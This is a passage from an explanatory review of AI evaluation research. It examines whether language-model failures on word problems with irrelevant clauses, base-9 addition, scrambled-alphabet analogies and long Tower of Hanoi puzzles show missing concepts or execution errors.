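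Some of the original failures are hard to explain as reasonable readings of the problem. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at prices explicitly described as current. The task is to calculate his bill today, given that inflation has raised prices and they were 10% lower a year ago. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, but the right answer is $291.

Irrelevant details can still lower the accuracy of more recent models. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a collection of Bengali school problems, adding two such details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. The doubt about ambiguity applies here too.

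Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the point inside a model where such failures arise. They wrote their own NoOp problems, along with control versions of the same length in which the added clause contains the same numbers but is less tempting, for example because the number is part of a description. They then took problems that Llama-3.3-70B got wrong only with the tempting clause. As the model processed each one, they replaced its internal activity over the question with its activity on the control version. Doing this at an early layer fully restored the model's tendency to give the right answer, but by layer 36 of 80 it had almost no effect.

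Their other experiments suggest that the model selects which operations to use between layers 22 and 36, before it inserts the numbers. The clause therefore seems to corrupt the plan rather than the arithmetic. Qu and Gomes also doubled the output of 134 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. This corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere. The model could evidently solve many of these problems without new information, which is evidence against a missing concept. However, the experiment can't settle whether ambiguity caused the failures, because a model that reasonably took the clause to matter would also plan a different calculation.

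Ivanova and colleagues propose a simple repair test in which the model is warned that some of the information may be irrelevant. Evaluators should also try the warning on problems with no extra clause, since such instructions can harm performance.

### How newer models do on the variants

As early as 2024, GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers in the problems changed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats the benchmark as saturated for the three models it covers, and takes their success as evidence of robust elementary arithmetic but not of advanced reasoning.

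Average scores on random variants can still hide failures. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched the templates for versions that are hard for a particular model. They measured how far the model's internal activity during a reply was from its activity during correct replies to the same template. They then changed one name or number at a time to increase that distance. The table gives the drop in accuracy from the original GSM8K problems for two of the models.

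| Model | Random variants | Variants found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2.3% even on the variants from the search. These are all open models from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Because the search is designed to find failures, the random variants better indicate how often a user would encounter one.

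At moderate distances, the wrong replies mostly contained small arithmetic errors, while at the largest distances the reasoning itself often went badly wrong. But the search starts from versions that the model has already solved, with the same logic but different names and numbers. A model that fails on the hardest versions therefore has a method that works on others, but applies it unreliably.

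## Do failures on unfamiliar versions of a task show a missing concept?

The variants in GSM-Symbolic change the names and numbers in a problem but keep the rules of arithmetic the same. A counterfactual variant changes an assumption behind the task, such as the order of the alphabet. A model that has learned a general procedure should still be able to follow it under the new assumption, but one that has mostly learned the usual answers should do much worse.

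### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built unfamiliar variants of 11 tasks. One variant is two-digit addition in base 9, where we carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 47, we start with 5 + 7, which is twelve, or one nine and three ones, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83. A model that adds in base 10 will answer 82.

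Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output under a set of assumptions w, which they call a world. They keep f the same and change w. If the two versions of the task are equally hard, the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the model's ability depends on the usual assumptions.

A model that answers 82 may be unable to carry at nine, or it may not have followed the instruction to use base 9. To tell these apart, each task has a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the changed assumption. For base 9, the model has to name the whole number after a given one. The number after 28 is 30, because there is no 29 in base 9.

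The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of the tasks, first with the usual assumption and then with the changed one. Where the researchers ran the check both with and without written steps, the table shows the result with them.

| Task | Changed assumption | Direct answer | With written steps | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Numbers are in base 9 | 100.0 → 23.4 | 98.2 → 38.6 | 90.0 |
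| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 58.4 → 18.6 | 73.5 → 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 93.8 → 74.1 | 98.8 → 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects by compass direction | The directions are rotated by 90° | 79.0 → 34.0 | 98.0 → 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in a card game | One rule of the game is reversed | 100.0 → 21.0 | 100.0 → 61.0 | 96.0 |

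Written steps helped with most of the changed tasks but closed none of the gaps, and they widened the gap for the rotated compass. GPT-4 passed most of the checks, so it wasn't simply ignoring the new assumptions. But a check covers only part of what a task requires. For example, a model can correctly give 30 as the number after 28 in base 9 and still be unable to work out that 5 + 7 is 13.

The changed version may also be harder. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10. But extra difficulty can't explain why GPT-4, answering directly, scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. The two should be about equally hard for anyone who works out the carries, but base 8 is probably much more common in the training data. GPT-4's base-8 score fell to 60.2% when it wrote out its steps, as one might expect if it had been recalling some of the sums. Wu and colleagues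 conclude that models have some general skill but often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer.

That claim is more modest than saying GPT-4 lacked the concept of carrying. When the prompt included 16 worked examples in base 9, GPT-4's score rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. The examples may have taught the model the procedure, or just prompted it to use one it already had. Wu and colleagues also concede that people might do worse in an unfamiliar base if they had little time, but think people could succeed with enough time to work and revise.

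These results come from an early version of GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about current models. The same method led to a longer dispute about analogies, in which later experiments tried to remove the suspected obstacle.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these letter-string puzzles as a simple way to study how people make analogies. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

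Similar puzzles might have been in GPT-3's training data, since several web pages discuss them. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, therefore put the alphabet in a random order, beginning x y l k w b f z t, and gave that order in the prompt.

They also made many of the changes two letters long instead of one. The 121 students they tested did about as well as on the original puzzles, but GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types. It held up on the other two, which can be solved by removing or rearranging letters.

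Hodel and West's comprehension check was lenient. They tested the changes separately, and GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on nearly every type, which they took as a sign of understanding. But a model that has lost two-thirds of its accuracy may well have misunderstood the new alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a better check. They reordered 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols, and asked models which letter or symbol came just before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time, even for letters that had moved. But on the simplest analogies it averaged 45.2% across all the alphabets, while people averaged 75.4%. The models' scores also fell much more than people's as the alphabets became less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that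 the models lacked the robustness of human analogy-making.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that scrambled alphabets also test counting, which language models are bad at. They argued that this auxiliary demand hides the models' ability to make analogies. They tested this on Hodel and West's alphabet with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of human participants. Without code, GPT-4 got 21.7% right.

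### Where analogy ends and counting begins

In one of these puzzles, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the model must change k w b f in the same way.

| Step | Working | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the first two strings | q, a and h stay the same, and v becomes m | Analogy |
| Measure the change | After v come g and then m, so m is two places on | Counting |
| Form a rule | Keep the first three letters and move the last one two places on | Analogy |
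| Match the strings | f has the same role as v | Analogy |
| Apply the rule | After f come z and then t, so the answer is k w b t | Counting |

Wrong answers can give a clue about which step failed. A model that answers k w b z has probably found the right kind of rule but moved one place instead of two. In k w b h, the h is two places after f in the ordinary alphabet, so the model may have gone back to the familiar order. A model that answers k w b m has copied the m from the example, which is a valid but less abstract rule.

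Marking each letter separately can also show which part of a puzzle a model gets wrong. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this for puzzles in the ordinary alphabet where the first letter moves back one place, as when b c d becomes a c d. After two worked examples, a Gemma model correctly kept the third letter unchanged every time, but replaced the first letter correctly only 23.6% of the time.

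Lewis and Mitchell object that nobody needs to convert letters to numbers to solve these puzzles. They are right, since a solver can move along the list from v to m without knowing that v is the sixteenth letter. In their simplest puzzles, the change is usually only one place, so there is little to count. If counting means working out numerical positions, it is a poor explanation for the drops they found. A broader difficulty with reading relations off an unfamiliar list could still explain them.

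Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check doesn't rule this out, because it tests only the last step in the table. The model sees a letter and has to name its neighbour. To find the rule, it has to do the reverse and work out how far apart two letters are. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters, from two places back to two places forward, it was right only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore pass the check and still be unable to find the rule.

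The 10.8% is suspiciously low, though, because guessing among the five possible intervals would be right about 20% of the time. GPT-4 may have misunderstood the question, for example by counting from the wrong end or including the starting letter.

### What changed along with the code

The two versions of GPT-4 that Webb and colleagues first compared differed in more than the tool. Their preprint (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) describes both set-ups.

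| | GPT-4 without code | GPT-4 with code |
|---|---|---|
| Type of reply | The answer only, with no explanation | Free, usually with long written reasoning |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Number of puzzles | 600 | 120 |
| Marking | Short answers in a fixed format | Researchers read each reply |
| If the model declined to answer | No special procedure | A new attempt until it answered |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0, the model picks the most probable one. The temperature and the number of puzzles probably matter less than the type of reply, because written reasoning could have raised the score even without code.

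The published version of the reply adds a test of written reasoning alone. GPT-4 did significantly better when it could reason in writing before answering, but still significantly worse than people or GPT-4 with code. Written reasoning therefore explains only some of the improvement.

In another control, Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 that could run code not to do so. It got 22.5% right, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on running code and not on another feature of that version. But if this model was also free to write out its reasoning, it should have gained something from that, which makes the two controls hard to reconcile.

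The reply still lacks a condition in which the model gets the positions but no code. An evaluator could print a number beside each letter of the alphabet and let GPT-4 reason in writing. If it did as well as with code, finding the positions was probably the main obstacle. If it still failed, the code must have helped in some other way.

In a puzzle that Webb and colleagues print in full, GPT-4 used code to convert q a h v into the positions 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m into 12, 13, 14, 17. It then stated the rule in words and used code again to apply it to k w b f. GPT-4 found the rule itself, which supports Webb and colleagues' account. But they also write that GPT-4 relied on code only to convert letters into positions, and in this example it also used code to apply the rule.

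The mistakes that GPT-4 made with code give further evidence about counting. In one type of puzzle, the model had to extend a sequence with the letter two places on. It got nine of ten wrong, each time treating the interval as one without using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the interval with code and answered correctly. A difficulty with counting would produce this pattern, although ten puzzles are few and the model chose when to use the tool.

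People solved only 51.5% of the puzzles with an interval of two. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles, or 58%. It failed all 20 puzzles that involve replacing an out-of-order letter, but in 16 of them its answer followed a different valid rule.

More than one rule can fit the example in a sorting puzzle. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the scrambled alphabet, so h r q a j should become j r q a h. But the example also swaps the second and fourth letters. A model that follows that rule will answer h a q r j, which is marked wrong. Over a third of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's sample also followed an alternative rule. Marking these answers wrong may be reasonable in a test of how abstractly a model thinks, but the answers are not evidence that it can't make analogies.

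Hodel and West published their puzzles before the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version used in the main experiment. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a new scrambled alphabet. The version with code did almost as well as before, so its success is unlikely to come from memorised answers.

### How current models do

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the scrambled-alphabet puzzles to five newer models. The table shows the percentage correct on 600 puzzles with each interval.

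| Model | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five beat the earlier human score of 51.5% on the harder puzzles. GPT-5.4 can follow an unfamiliar alphabetical order, apparently without a code tool, so the claim that language models in general can't do this is out of date.

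The study doesn't show why GPT-4 failed, because it didn't give any model the positions of the letters or run any model with reasoning turned off, the two conditions that would help most. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the easier puzzles, so more reasoning helped. Running the puzzles on GPT-5.4's no-reasoning setting, which Jiang and Zhai used in their tests of logical order, would show how much of its success depends on reasoning. The model may now count reliably in its chain of thought, or it may have become better at some other step.

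All the puzzles use Hodel and West's alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so newer models could have been trained on it. Webb and colleagues addressed this problem for GPT-4 by testing it with a new alphabet, but someone would have to repeat that test for GPT-5.4.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. On puzzles about replacing an out-of-order letter, with an interval of two, Qwen3.8-27B scored only 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. These models may be unable to find the letter that breaks the order, or they may be following another valid rule, which Long and colleagues mark wrong because they accept only exact matches with the intended answer. GPT-4 with code failed every puzzle of this type, mostly for that second reason. Someone should read the wrong answers before treating these scores as evidence of a conceptual gap. Some of GLM-5.3's failures might also come from running out of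 tokens, as it often did on Gull and colleagues' engineering problems. It was the slowest model here, at about 64 seconds per puzzle with an interval of one.

### Is order part of the analogy?

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged seven to nine and four language models on short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a made-up list of symbols. Children scored 62% in the Latin alphabet, 66% in Greek and 67% with symbols. GPT-4o scored 85% in the Latin alphabet, but fell to 63% in Greek and 48% with symbols.

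The models had no trouble with symbols when the rule was to repeat one, which doesn't depend on order, but they struggled when the rule was to move back or to move two places forward. This suggests that they could recognise a change and apply it to new material, but had more difficulty using an unfamiliar order.

Results from Claude 3.5 complicate this explanation. When Stevenson and colleagues asked directly for the letters or symbols before and after a given one, the model did about equally well with all three lists. Its score on the analogies still fell from 68% in the Latin alphabet to 46% with symbols. It could find the neighbours when asked, but did worse when it also had to work out that it needed them. The model may be weak at analogy, or the ten-token limit on its answers may have left too little room to do both. Letting it write out its reasoning would help separate these explanations.

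Lewis and Mitchell have evidence from another task that counting isn't the only obstacle. They gave GPT-4 grids of digits with one cell missing, much like the picture puzzles in intelligence tests. Replacing the digits with symbols, in puzzles where numerical order didn't matter, hardly changed its score. But when they moved the missing cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, its score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly. The new position requires no extra counting, and GPT-4 correctly identified the missing cell in all nine checks. However, GPT-4 had to reply with the answer alone. A model trained to continue text may also complete a pattern more easily at the end than in the middle, so the drop may be another effect of the format.

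Studying a model's internal representations has not settled the question. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether Llama-3.1 70B represents "next" in a similar way across different alphabets. If it did, the representations should become gradually less alike as the alphabet becomes more scrambled, but they showed no such pattern. According to the paper, differences between the tasks could also explain this result.

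GPT-4's success with code is good evidence that it could find and transfer a rule once it had the letters' positions, so its failures without code don't show that it lacked the concept of analogy. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could do this with any unfamiliar material, because the code turned the scrambled letters into ordinary numbers, and GPT-4 had surely seen many number patterns in training. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did so without being instructed to.

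Part of the disagreement is about what letter-string analogies are meant to test. Lewis and Mitchell count understanding what "next" means in a new order as one of the abstract abilities the puzzles measure, while Webb and colleagues think finding the next letter only supplies the material for an analogy. The same failure is therefore a conceptual gap on the first view and the effect of an auxiliary demand on the second. Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by reporting separate scores for finding the relation, matching the strings and locating the letters.

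## Do failures on long puzzles show a limit of reasoning or of execution?

A model can know a procedure and still make a mistake when it has to repeat it hundreds of times. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles beyond a certain size, and took this as a limit of the models' reasoning. Critics replied that the models knew how to solve the puzzles but could not, or did not, write out such long solutions.

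### The puzzles and the collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and moves the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

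The Apple researchers used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules.

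They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. A single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero past a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. R1, for example, solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers but almost none with nine disks. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then began to write less near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though most replies were well below the length limit.

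As a repair test, the researchers then put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that not knowing the method wasn't the problem. The test is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in that prompt is only to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still has to find the right moves itself.

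### The published reply

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections. One was that the models ran out of tokens. The original calculation assumed that a model had to repeat the full list of moves at every step, which would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that the models wrote the list only once. At about ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000. Lawsen corrected the calculation and accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit.

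The corrected version argues instead that models choose to stop early. In someone else's rerun of the puzzle, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Stopping early could explain some failures, and perhaps some of the drop in written reasoning. But a model that only stops early leaves an unfinished list of legal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, with the first typically around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. Counting unfinished lists separately from lists with illegal moves would show how many failures stopping explains.

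Lawsen's strongest objection concerns River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it. They have since dropped these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. The impossible cases were a scoring artefact, but they did not cause the collapse in the models' performance.

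### Which failures remained in a rerun

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They limited River Crossing to solvable cases, and the model solved even the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because these versions have very few solutions. It had little difficulty with boats for two, including the three-pair version that the earlier models had failed. Those failures were therefore not a general limit of reasoning models.

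Gemini still failed consistently on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with about eight or more disks when the researchers shortened each reply by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output length doesn't fully explain the failures and that the models have some cognitive limitation. The first conclusion follows from their results, but the second is less certain. Splitting the solution into short replies doesn't reduce the total number of moves, so the model has just as many chances to make a fatal mistake. It also has to work out how to continue from an unfamiliar position each time. The looping is harder to explain as simple slips, since the models followed the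 rules but lost track of the plan.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of making all T moves correctly is then pᵀ. The table shows this chance for three values of p.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
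| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

On the Tower of Hanoi, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would seem to master eight disks and fail at twelve, even though its reasoning is equally good on both. The collapse looks sudden partly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

The same assumptions give the number of moves a model can make before its chance of a perfect run falls to s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this as:

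H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 moves without an error. At 99.9% accuracy that rises to 693 moves, and at 99.99% to 6,931. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete about ten times as many moves, so a small gain in accuracy on single moves can look like a large gain in reasoning on a long puzzle.

### Why the simple formula fails

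The results in *The Illusion of Thinking* imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move changes with the size of the puzzle. If its first mistake comes around move 50 with eight disks, its error rate is roughly 2% per move. At that rate, it should solve only 53% of five-disk towers, but it solves nearly all of them. It also gets past move 100 with ten disks, but sometimes makes its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

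Length also can't explain why the model made 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong around move 4 in River Crossing. Its written reasoning on an even smaller River Crossing puzzle, with two pairs, contains mistakes about the rule. It rejected a legal position because it overlooked that an actor's own agent was present, and later accepted an illegal one. These mistakes are better evidence of trouble with the rule than an error after hundreds of moves, though they come from only one example.

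Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature 0. Its accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi, so random token choice is not the main cause. But a model can make execution errors without randomness, just as a faulty calculator can give the same wrong answer every time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested a different account of how errors build up. They assume that small inaccuracies in a model's attention mechanism, which picks out relevant earlier tokens, accumulate over a long task. The model gives a wrong answer once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable quantities: r, the noise rate, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the chance of getting a task of length c right simplifies to:

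accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, the new formula predicts accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent, the same 63% at length 100 would imply 79% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. The new formula therefore predicts that accuracy stays nearly perfect for longer and then falls more steeply.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, while the independent-error formula did not. One task was a Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks and a simple rule for choosing every move. Accuracy collapsed on this task too, and they attribute the collapse to accumulated noise rather than failed reasoning.

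A good fit is only modest evidence for that cause, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure, which suggests that the model had been switching methods. Testing a fix gives more direct support. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, so that each digit carried a label for its place, Flash outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. Flash already had a method for multiplying but had trouble keeping track of the digits.

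### Supplying the plan

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs almost no planning. They gave the model a list of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt contained all the necessary information, and the word named at each turn determined the next step.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Since it could do each part of the task, this is a failure of execution.

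Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made later. Larger models were more accurate after a long history of correct answers, but past errors still made them less accurate. Reasoning removed this effect of past errors in the Qwen3 models, so the effect may not explain the failures in *The Illusion of Thinking*, where reasoning models wrote the whole solution in one reply.

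In another test, models received many words at once and had to give only the final total. Without written steps, even very large models could handle no more than about six words. The table shows how many words four reasoning models could add with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

A better plan can't explain these differences, because every model had the same one. However, Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on such a simple task doesn't guarantee success on long real-world tasks, where a model must choose among many actions and may be able to undo its mistakes.

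### One move at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning phase, to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Their program discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling replies for each move until one answer led by three votes.

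If errors are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that voting with a lead of k picks the right move is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the full solution has a 99.9% chance of success. In practice the errors were not entirely independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. But when the model had to make only one move at a time, its error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks.

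Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the puzzle, but without voting, and their model failed at eight disks. The success with 20 disks shows that failure on a tower with many disks is poor evidence that a model can't apply the rules. The experiment didn't test whether gpt-4.1-mini could have planned the solution, since the prompt supplied the strategy and a program kept track of the position.

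Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and tested each step separately. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 had the same problem on larger boards, mostly at different steps.

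The researchers also separated choosing a move from updating the board, and found that most of o4-mini's errors in Checker Jumping came from updating the board. On its hardest steps, o4-mini usually left one checker out of a long row of identical red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Copying a long row of identical letters is an auxiliary demand and has little to do with understanding how checkers move, although such consistent errors could easily look like a conceptual gap. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, which would be a good repair test, but they didn't try it.

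Researchers had the model write eight moves ahead and combined forecasts made from neighbouring positions. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts this way, compared with none when it voted on isolated steps. The model could often get a hard step right when it started from an earlier position.

The Tower of Hanoi results are less clear-cut, because most of o4-mini's errors came from choosing the wrong move even though it had the strategy. It applied the strategy correctly most of the time, so it evidently could use it, but not reliably.

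### Accepting a program as the answer

Asking for a program also removes the burden of writing out every move. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate it precisely. The replies took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while a full list of moves would have taken more than 300,000.

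Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for these puzzles were probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem. This is a fair reason not to treat the program as proof of understanding, but it also weakens their own conclusion, because a model that has memorised a correct general solution does not fail for lack of a method.

A less familiar task would be a better test. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems designed to differ from their training data. At a depth of 15, Sol got all ten problems right and Opus got six. At a depth of 127, each got 3 out of 100. Incomplete replies did not cause these failures. When a model could write and run code, accuracy was 88%, compared with 1% without code at the greatest depth. As with programs for word problems, this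 suggests that most of the failures without code were errors in carrying out the method.

### Newer models and a different kind of failure

Newer models can generally solve larger puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which used nine kinds of puzzle, GPT-5 Pro remained reliable up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty on most of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on puzzles with many constraints or steps. Models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi and failed sooner on puzzles such as Checker Jumping and Rubik's Cube, so the number of moves is still a poor measure of difficulty.

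For the strongest models of late 2026, length may matter even less. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models on 50 mazes, 35 of which had a switch and a gate. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, while no earlier model solved more than 4. Path length explained about 21% of the variation in Claude Opus 4.8's progress, but only 2% of Astra's and 0.3% of Opus 5.5's. Astra and Opus 5.5 both solved some mazes that took more than 75 actions.

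Neither model solved a single maze with a switch and a gate. The researchers found that both models treated the unfamiliar object as if it followed a familiar convention. Compounding errors can't explain this, because the switch and gate sharply reduced progress even on paths of the same length. These failures are better candidates for a conceptual gap than a mistake on the hundredth move of a Tower of Hanoi. A tiny maze with one switch and one gate would be a suitable comprehension check, because the route would be too short to explain a failure.

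## Can a model state a concept correctly and still fail to use it?

A model may explain that two draws are dependent when the first changes the chances for the second, and still answer 9/25 to the marble problem. Since the model can define the concept, unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the answer. If it also fails with raffle tickets and playing cards, on questions short enough to leave little room for slips, there is a good case that it has a conceptual gap. This is the most direct evidence of such a gap that an evaluator can get from a model's answers alone.

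In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model states a concept correctly but fails to use it. They named these failures after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

### Why a definition means more from a person

An exam can test only a few uses of a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one question is enough to expose it.

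Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that takes a piece of text and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of all interpretations that people have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which the following holds:

if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

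A person who answers every keystone question about a concept correctly must understand the concept. But a model may misunderstand it in a way no person would, and then it can pass the keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. If this happens often, a high score on an exam written for people is weak evidence that a model understands the subject.

### How often models failed to use what they had defined

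The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and analogy), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Nash equilibrium) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They used definitions as the basic test of understanding. They tested seven models, all now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

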